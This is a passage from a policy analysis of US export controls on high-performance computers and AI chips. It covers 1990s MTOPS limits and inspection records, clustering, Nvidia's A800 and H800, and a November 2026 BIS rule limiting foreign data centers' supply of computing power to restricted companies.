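Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department had 24 hours to pass the notice to other agencies. If any of them objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a license. The act also required the department to check every such computer after delivery.

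In *Export Controls* (1999), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first results. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters gave notice of 938 sales. Officials let 828 go ahead without a license and required license applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision. The other nine notices were incomplete or concerned sales that already needed a license.

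Returning an application blocked the sale but didn't always stop the buyer from getting computers. In some cases the exporter withdrew the application and supplied computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no license, so nobody had to hide anything or set up a front company. These computers were less powerful, but the act didn't limit how many a buyer could get.

The 16 approved licenses all carried the same conditions. The buyer could not resell the computer without permission and had to follow a security plan, while the exporter had to confirm delivery and installation. The exporter's duties were much lighter than the continuing monitoring in the 2026 draft, because they ended once the computer was running.

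#### What inspectors found

In the act's first year, American companies exported 390 computers that required a check. The Commerce Department had completed 104 of those checks, or 27 percent, by the time it reported to Congress.

| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
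| Others | 35 | 9 |

Most of the shortfall was in China, which allowed no checks on the 105 computers shipped before its June 1998 arrangement with the United States. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese certificate the arrangement called for, because American rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one. Outside China, officials checked about half the machines.

The department described all 104 completed checks as favorable, but this left out an unfinished check, which had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently violating the rules.

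A favorable inspection result meant that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the license or exception. Inspectors recorded its serial number and location, asked who could use it remotely, and considered whether the site's security seemed too strict for a commercial business. These visits were good for confirming where a computer was but less useful for learning how it was used, because an engineer could run a weapons calculation one week and show an inspector a weather forecast the next.

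The backlog grew to about 700 checks by January 2002, although some were for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Clinton administration considered unannounced visits impossible to arrange in any country.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

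Even perfect inspections would have covered only the computers above the limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the whole system was "ineffective" because it controlled machines individually, and buyers could link uncontrolled ones into clusters. When the administration raised the tier 3 limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy.

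GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country, and a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox found in 1999 that Chinese users were linking less powerful computers to increase their speed. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony summarizing a 1998 report, had found little foreign competition in tier 3 countries and no reported lost sales, so restricting American sales could still limit access to powerful stand-alone computers, but it could not stop buyers from linking smaller ones together.

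#### How the formula treated links

The formula behind the MTOPS rating could in fact account for links between processors. In the version that BIS printed in BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the fastest processor counted in full and each additional one at a discount:

total = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the rating of one processor, and C is a multiplier that discounts that rating according to the processor's place in the order and the speed of its links. For processors that don't share memory but have links of at least 20 megabytes per second, C is 0.75 for the second to the 32nd, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slower links reduce C in proportion, except for the second to the 12th processors if they are reasonably fast.

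Suppose a buyer links personal computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, about the speed of the best mass-market processor in August 2000.

| Number of computers | Simple sum | Rating with links of 20 megabytes per second | Rating with links of 5 megabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 38,500 | 29,750 | 29,750 |
| 100 | 350,000 | about 209,000 | about 76,000 |

Eleven ordinary computers together would have exceeded the limit of 28,000. But the formula required exporters to combine processors only if the processors, or the hardware connecting them, were specially designed to work together, so a shop selling 11 separate computers did not have to add up their power. The main weakness was that the license requirement applied to each machine, even though officials could estimate a cluster's power.

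#### Were clusters as good?

GAO's sources disagreed about how far clusters could replace supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated in 2000 that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff without the supplier's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations also could not be divided into parts that ran at the same time.

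The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable in capability to a stand-alone machine. GAO cited the analysis in 2002 to criticize a further increase in the limit, arguing that countries of concern could now buy computers they had struggled to build. The State Department replied that clustering had already made the computers impossible to control effectively.

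GAO was right in 2000 that the controls could not limit a country's total computing power, but calling them "ineffective" was too sweeping. A license requirement could still delay a buyer whose calculations needed one closely connected machine.

### Rising limits and rejected remedies

The administration kept raising the tier 3 limit, which for civilian buyers increased 27-fold in six years.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
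|---|---|
| Rules of January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials based these figures largely on what manufacturers expected to sell. The August 2000 limit was just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor computer due early the next year. The administration based the 2002 limit on servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which it said ten companies would soon offer. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making such a server.

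Demand for such powerful machines was also low in the restricted countries. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved all but one. American manufacturers would have lost few sales if the limit had stayed the same.

In 2000 GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing or improving the controls. It did not test whether they were feasible, and most did not address clustering. Several resemble measures that governments and researchers have proposed for AI chips.

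| Idea | Objection or limitation |
|---|---|
| Count processors instead of MTOPS | Experts did not agree on what counted as a processor |
| Rate each computer by the most processors it could hold | Buyers could still link computers after delivery |
| Tag computers and monitor them remotely | It needed the buyer's cooperation and could not show the purpose of the work |
| Raise the limit to what clusters could achieve | Officials would struggle to choose a level and apply it consistently |
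| Control networking equipment | Factories around the world made it cheaply |
| Control computers by the speed of their connection to memory | It targeted specialized supercomputers rather than clusters |
| Prepare military countermeasures | It would not stop other countries from getting the computers |

GAO asked the Commerce Department to convene experts to assess the options. According to GAO's later record of its recommendations, a panel from government and industry met in 2004 and agreed on a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. BIS adopted it in April 2006.

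The new measure counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies the speed by a weight. Vector processors, which can apply one instruction to a list of numbers, get a weight of 0.9, and other processors get 0.3. When the limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, vector computers needed a license above about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second, and other computers needed one above 2.5 trillion.

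This change did not restore control over clusters. BIS wrote that the limit took account of computing power already available abroad, such as Chinese clusters of ordinary machines. BIS focused instead on specialized systems that were harder to copy. It had also considered formulas that included the speed of the links between computers, but found that all the alternatives were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

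### The 2022 limit on links between AI chips

In October 2022 BIS again used link speed as a criterion for export controls, this time for individual chips. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding links to ordinary working memory. It applied to sales to China, generally with a presumption of denial. Chips also had to reach a processing threshold equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 to be covered, so the rule did not apply to fast chips with slow links.

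Nvidia made two such chips for the Chinese market. The A800 was a version of its A100, and the H800 was a version of the H100. Each kept the original's speed on the 8-bit or 16-bit numbers used in AI, but had slower NVLink connections.

| Chip | NVLink speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Controlled for China in October 2022 | Controlled under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | about 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
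| A800 | 400 | about 5,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |

BIS removed the link-speed limit in October 2023 and made computing power the main test. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI. BIS also added a density test at the same time to address smaller chips linked together.

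#### DeepSeek's cluster

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed how useful these chips were when it released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 2025 diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 for model weights.

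DeepSeek's engineers designed the model and its software around the slower links. V3 contains many small specialized networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The engineers restricted each piece to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers. They also scheduled much of the communication to happen while the chips were calculating.

These measures took skill, but the H800's links were still fast. Under the 2022 rule, the chip kept 400 gigabytes per second, 400 times the speed that BIS later considered allowing between an approved group of chips and outside ones. The rule also set no limit on the number of chips in a cluster. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that a modest cut in link speed doesn't work, but weaker evidence that a severe one wouldn't. Experiments with infrequent communication between sites are more relevant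 to a severe cut.

The 2,048 H800s used to train V3 had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, the same as 540 GB300s, or 810 if measured by 8-bit performance. If the 1,000-chip limit for the 2026 draft's lowest band referred to GB300s, one exempt installation could have trained V3 without linking to another. If it counted any controlled chip, the V3 cluster would have been more than twice the limit.

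### The 2022 definition of a supercomputer

The October 2022 rule from BIS also restricted goods that an exporter knew were for a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that could reach at least 100 petaFLOPS (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaFLOPS on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). That is enough space for 400 racks of the size BIS used as an example.

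An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second using its tensor cores, the circuits that specialize in multiplying grids of numbers. The number of H100s needed is therefore

100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,500

These would fill about 190 eight-chip servers. At four servers to a rack, they would need fewer than 50 racks and easily fit in the permitted volume. Without the tensor cores, the 64-bit speed is about half as high, so the number of chips is about 3,000. The 32-bit threshold also gives about 3,000 chips.

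This definition comes closer to an installation threshold than the computer limits of the 1990s did. It covers the finished system, so a buyer can't avoid it by splitting an order of 1,500 chips into ten shipments. But it works only if the exporter knows about the system and the chips are close together. If an owner put 750 H100s in each of two distant buildings and joined them by fiber, neither building would contain a supercomputer under the definition.

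The number formats also suit scientific computing better than AI. A GB300 performs about 80 trillion 32-bit operations per second and very few 64-bit ones, so it would take about 2,500 of them to reach the threshold. A thousand GB300s would fall well below it, although their combined TPP equals that of 3,800 H100s.

### What applies to the 2026 draft

The draft would have avoided the worst mistake of the 1990s, which still let a buyer in 2000 purchase hundreds of computers below the limit without telling anyone. Under the draft, even an installation with fewer than 1,000 chips would have needed a license or an exemption with conditions, and chips added at the same site would presumably have counted toward the next size band. Buyers could still have divided their purchases among front companies or separate sites, but doing so would have required deception.

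Advanced AI chips are also easier to control than earlier computers were. In 2000 manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of processors and computers a month for general use. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) acknowledged that the widespread availability of parts and technical knowledge made the controls harder to sustain. Today a few companies design advanced AI chips, and American rules apply to the foreign factories that make them. A government can therefore require a handful of suppliers to build in security features, which it could not have done for every personal computer.

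Those suppliers can also use signed software, which partly addresses the warning from GAO's experts that buyers could tamper with monitoring devices when nobody was watching. The experts also objected that remote monitoring can't show what a computer is being used for, and signed software doesn't solve that problem. Networking equipment is still widely available, so a limit on linking would have to work mainly through the chips.

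Linking is a bigger problem now in one respect. Clusters in 2000 were poor at some of the military calculations that worried officials, so the controls still had some value. But AI training divides well among thousands of chips, which arrive already linked in racks.

The inspection record is encouraging for the draft's largest bands but not for its smallest. A government could visit a few dozen very large data centers more easily than 390 scattered computers, if the host countries agreed. But exempt installations could number in the thousands, and the Commerce Department did not manage to check even 390 machines in 1998, so it would have had to rely on exporters to monitor most of the exempt installations.

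The draft might also have come under the same pressure to relax its limits. The 1998 defense act required the president to justify each increase in the control threshold to Congress by considering foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in 2000, in 2002 and again in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), but the increases took effect anyway. If the draft's bands counted chips regardless of their power, its limits would have loosened with each new generation of chips, and no president would have had to justify the change.

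## The rule in force: computing power supplied to restricted companies

Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data center if it knows the data center will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies this threshold only to the computing power those companies receive, so a data center with no restricted customers counts as zero, however many chips it installs.

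The rule responds to a business in renting out computing power that grew up around the earlier controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by trade lawyers, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in a neighboring country. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand, using material distilled from American models. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (2026) cites a report that this model was one of the main reasons for the rule.

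### What 12 million TPP allows

The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. National Law Review estimates that it would take four GB300 racks to exceed it, based on a TPP of 54,000 per chip. Nvidia's specifications for the full rack imply 60,000 per chip, so three racks would exceed it, with a total TPP of almost 13 million. An operator that relied on the 54,000 figure could cross the threshold by accident.

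TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not for how long. A Chinese company renting 757 H100s would need more than four years at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, so it could not practically train one of the largest models on a single rental of that size. But the same 757 chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. BIS wants to stop restricted companies from training or running advanced models that could support military and intelligence work, and a rental just below the threshold would still help them do both.

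The threshold is nevertheless low by earlier standards. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, enough power for several thousand H100s.

The control does not cover data centers in the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, and a transfer (in-country) can only happen abroad, according to National Law Review. A Chinese company that could not rent 5,000 H100s in Warsaw without a license might therefore rent them in Virginia. The control does cover American companies' data centers abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a Microsoft site in Poland must observe the same threshold as a Polish company's site.

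BIS will review applications under the new control case by case. Katten notes that direct sales to restricted companies still generally face a presumption of denial, so a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a large group of chips than of buying it. This makes some sense because an operator can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, while chips the customer owns may disappear.

### One customer at one site or two

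Suppose a data center in Warsaw rents 700 H100s to one Chinese company. The chips have an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million, so the new control does not apply, but an older one might. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips "for" a restricted company. BIS now says this covers a data center where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it uses more than 50 percent of the total computing power. If the data center has 1,000 H100s, the Chinese company uses 70 percent of them, so the older control applies and a license is required. If it has 5,000, the company uses 14 percent and neither control applies.

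Now suppose the operator has sites in Warsaw and Kraków, each with 5,000 H100s, and rents the Chinese company 400 at each. Each rental has an aggregate TPP of 6.3 million, well below the threshold. If the sites count as "linked data centers", BIS adds the two figures and gets 12.7 million, so the operator needs a license.

| Rental to one restricted company | TPP counted | Over 12 million? | Over 50 percent of the computing power? |
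|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at a site with 1,000 | 11.1 million | No | Yes |
| 700 H100s at a site with 5,000 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 400 H100s at each of two separate sites with 5,000 | 6.3 million per site | No | No |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites with 5,000 | 12.7 million | Yes | No |

A fiber cable between the sites would probably not be enough for them to count as linked. Law firms agree that the sites must operate as a unified whole, but they paraphrase the test differently. According to Morrison Foerster, linked sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Katten lists the same three features but joins them with "or". If the sites in Warsaw and Kraków only keep copies of each other's data, they might be linked under Katten's wording but not under Morrison Foerster's. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the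 computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

#### Why the rule counts links instead of forbidding them

The 2026 draft needed its no-clustering condition because it exempted small installations, and several of them could be linked into a large one. Under the November rule, size matters only when a restricted company uses the chips. The Polish operator can link its two sites and use all 10,000 H100s for European customers without asking permission. The link matters only when the operator adds up the computing power it supplies to the Chinese company.

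This spares most buyers the software, the monitoring and the difficulty of proving that they have not connected their machines. It also handles DiLoCo and similar training methods better, since these can work over slow connections. National Law Review quotes the November rule as covering "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", and the accounts of the rule mention no minimum connection speed.

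The approach works less well when the customer links the sites. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and train one model across all ten sites. At peak speed, the combined chips would perform 10^26 operations in about five months. Epoch AI's trend implies that training across ten sites would take 1.6 times as much computation, which would extend the time to about eight months. The sites might count as linked once they worked together, but each operator would know only about its own rental. Because the license requirement depends on knowledge, it might not apply to any of the operators.

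### Several restricted customers

It is unclear how BIS will count several restricted customers at one data center. Suppose the Warsaw site rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Together they receive 12.7 million TPP, but each receives only 6.3 million.

BIS's summary refers to supplying "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, which suggests that their computing power is counted together. Its explanation a few pages later refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each company. WilmerHale describes counting the computing power that restricted "companies" receive at a data center. Katten describes a threshold for "a" company and advises operators to track computing power for each customer group.

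A cloud provider with 20 Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would supply 31.7 million TPP in total but only 1.6 million to any one company. Counting each company separately fits the concern about training, since 20 unrelated companies running 20 small projects are not building a large model together. But it would let one organization evade the rule by renting through several front companies, just as a buyer could split an order under a small-quantity exemption. BIS could address both problems by counting companies separately unless they share an owner or work on the same project. Until it clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will probably use the combined total.

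### Indirect customers and missing information

The control also covers computing power that reaches a restricted company through someone else. According to Holland & Knight, BIS explains that this includes customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted company, take part in training them or provide models to it. For example, a German software firm might rent 1,000 H100s in Warsaw to train a model for a Chinese carmaker.

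Providing a finished model is harder to assess. If the German firm trains a model for European hospitals and later sells a copy to a hospital in Shanghai, the rule, read literally, might count all the computing power used to train it. BIS probably had closer relationships in mind, but the wording does not clearly exclude such a sale.

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under American export rules includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A supplier that wants to sell another 1,000 H100s to the Warsaw data center must do roughly the following.

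1. It asks the data center for information about its customer checks, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers.
2. It considers how much computing power the restricted companies use or will use, including at linked sites.
3. If the figure is above 12 million TPP, it applies for a license. No license exception is available unless BIS provides one.
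4. If the data center refuses to answer or doesn't have the information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes that it knew of a restricted use.
5. If it ships without a license, it sends the data center the required notice about changes of use and customer checks. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the supplier must keep a record of this notice.

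The ownership check is broader than the license requirement. Whether a license is required depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the check must also cover indirect ownership and control. BIS says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Singaporean start-up with a Chinese minority investor is not necessarily a restricted company, but the data center must identify the investor and consider whether it controls the start-up.

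BIS can also notify a supplier or operator directly that it needs a license for particular items, because of the risk that those items will be put to a restricted use. This lets officials act on intelligence that the supplier doesn't have.

### Changes of use and existing services

A data center's customers can change long after its chips arrive. If the Warsaw operator bought 2,000 H100s for Polish customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer (in-country), even though the chips don't move, and the operator needs a license. The same applies if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

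The requirement also covers chips built into a foreign product. American export rules often exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts. Under the November rule, a company can't use that exemption for a server if it knows someone will use the chips inside for a restricted purpose.

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to restricted companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Services that began after publication get no grace period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule leaves important questions about which existing arrangements qualify. For instance, an operator might have signed a contract in October but not switched on the servers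 until December.

WilmerHale points out a more basic gap, that BIS does not identify which prohibition an existing service would violate. A data center that keeps serving the same customers has not exported anything or changed how it uses the chips. The practical threat is that BIS could cut off its future chip supply, which may be enough to deter a growing cloud company.

A supplier can still deliver chips under the old terms within 30 days if they were already on their way to a buyer when the rule took effect and ended their license-free status.

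### The exclusion for recommender systems

Under the new control, restricted companies can use any amount of computing power without a license if they use it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. An example is the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exclusion could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations.

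The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose, and it must not generate new text, images, video or software, or contain a model that does. A Chinese retailer that rents 2,000 H100s to rank products qualifies, but not if it adds a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions or trains a language model on the same chips at night. As more recommender systems use generative models to interpret what customers want, fewer will qualify.

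Anyone relying on the exclusion must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP supplied and the checks performed. These reports show BIS who is using the exclusion, but they don't prove how the chips are used. A customer has an obvious reason to describe its work as permitted.

The rule also seems inconsistent. Katten note that, under BIS's explanation, operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a license. The regulation excludes such systems with no time limit. The regulation would normally prevail over the explanation, but Katten advise companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

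### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement has no size threshold and does not depend on who rents the chips. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur needs a license for a single eight-chip server, while one in Warsaw does not. BIS will review applications case by case, taking into account how well the country enforces its export controls and cooperates with American officials.

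Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licenses, but their suppliers must report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the reports cover:

- the parties and their ultimate parents;
- the destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, classification and TPP;
- the quantity and date.

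These reports include quantities, which the buyer's form under the 2025 small-quantity exception left out. BIS could use them to add up a company's purchases from different suppliers and notice an unusual increase. But the reports cover only American companies, which BIS considers the safer buyers in these countries. BIS must rely on license applications for local companies.

The exclusion gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. Microsoft could put 100,000 chips in Malaysia without a license under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for a license for its first server. Microsoft would still need permission to supply more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies from that site.

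The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing under American export rules.

Holland & Knight lists a further license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. BIS had already exempted the UAE government and certain named companies from licensing in July, so the November provision probably keeps the requirement for everyone else there.

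### What BIS removed and what it kept

When BIS removed the 2025 diffusion rule, it also removed the rule's country groups, controls on model weights, exceptions for allied and small buyers, and approvals for national and universal operators. BIS kept its authority over chips made abroad with American technology, a separate exception for manufacturing, and its general program for approving trusted foreign buyers.

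It also tightened the rules for factories that make or package advanced chips. Without these changes, a Chinese company that could neither buy nor rent advanced chips might have designed its own and ordered them from a foreign factory. The factory now has fewer ways to show that such a chip falls outside the controls, and may need a license unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight warns that this will immediately disrupt some designers in friendly countries. Israeli companies, for example, can't obtain the "authorized" status open to designers from many allied countries, so BIS must approve each one individually.

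### Can BIS regulate a computing service?

BIS's powers cover exports of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip sends it data and receives results, but the chip never moves. In 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not apply to computing capacity provided in this way, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

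BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to AI chips through cloud services. WilmerHale notes that BIS appeared to think it needed this change in the law. The bill has some support from both parties but has not passed. When the press reported plans for the rule in August 2026, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie said it was "widely acknowledged" that the Commerce Department could not enforce a regulation on remote access, and Tom's Hardware expected legal challenges.

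The best defense of the rule is that it formally regulates hardware. A supplier needs a license to ship chips for a particular use, and BIS has long controlled exports according to their use. Its 2022 restrictions on goods for Chinese supercomputers worked the same way. Wiley's lawyers similarly conclude that the rule substantially narrows the older advice without entirely overturning it. BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle whether it already has the authority for the rule, since an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it has.

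This defense is strong for new sales but weaker when a data center that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer, because the only new event is a service. A court would have to decide whether renting the same chips to a different customer is a change of end use, and therefore a transfer (in-country). The 90-day deadline for existing services is the hardest part to defend, because an operator can violate it without changing anything.

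### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of existing ones and says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. In its view, the words "for an entity" always covered both the company that received the chips and a restricted company that bought them through someone else or was the main remote user of the data center. BIS urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

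Lawyers have criticized this claim. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review compares them to discovering that a new toaster had been on the counter for years. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services, and BIS had not withdrawn its advice that its rules did not cover them. At the time, Mondaq described the ownership requirement as a way to stop companies from obtaining chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. BIS's May 2026 guidance clarifying the requirement also dealt with subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

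BIS has a reasonable argument about the most extreme cases. If an operator bought 10,000 chips to fill a building that a Chinese company had agreed to rent in full, one could naturally say the chips were for that company. The argument is much weaker for a data center with many customers where one Chinese company happened to use 51 percent of the computing power, because an operator could hardly have inferred that percentage from the word "for".

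The dispute makes it harder for operators to decide whether to report themselves. A company that does so might be treated more leniently, but it would also be admitting to a violation that a court might not recognize. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer first.

### The burden on operators

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that, under the rule, data center operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. Katten advises operators to add contract terms that forbid restricted use and resale and let the operator audit or suspend a customer. It also suggests that banks lending to data centers check compliance, because a project could lose its chip supply or a major tenant.

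Some customers have good reasons not to disclose whom they serve. A German firm developing software for a client may have promised to keep the client's identity secret, and a cloud reseller may not want to give its customer list to a larger competitor. Under the rule, the data center could lose its next shipment if they refuse.

The burden is lighter than it would have been under a worldwide license requirement. An operator without restricted customers can still buy chips for ordinary use in most countries if it can answer its supplier's questions. Some sites are also too small to reach the new threshold of 12 million TPP. The Warsaw hospital with 144 GB300s has 8.6 million TPP, so it would stay below the threshold even if it rented every chip to a Chinese company. But it could exceed the 50 percent limit under the older control, so its supplier may still ask who uses the machines.

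BIS could reduce the work by requiring detailed checks only for large rentals, but small customers may be fronts for the same organization, and ownership checks are one of the few ways to find out. A standard form would help honest operators more, because every supplier could accept the same answers instead of writing its own questionnaire.

### The first weeks

In early December 2026, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too short a time to show whether it had reduced Chinese companies' access to computing power. Companies began responding before BIS released it. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, Nvidia told data center operators earlier in November that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That would keep Chinese customers below the 50 percent limit in BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but it would not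 keep a large data center below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet Nvidia's condition and still rent Chinese companies more than six times that much computing power.

A week before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures could help reveal missing chips but would not show who was renting the rest.

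The American government appears to have been divided over the rule. BIS's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale see this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. On the day the Commerce Department announced the rule, President Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that he has also commented on possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear what policy might follow.

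BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues.
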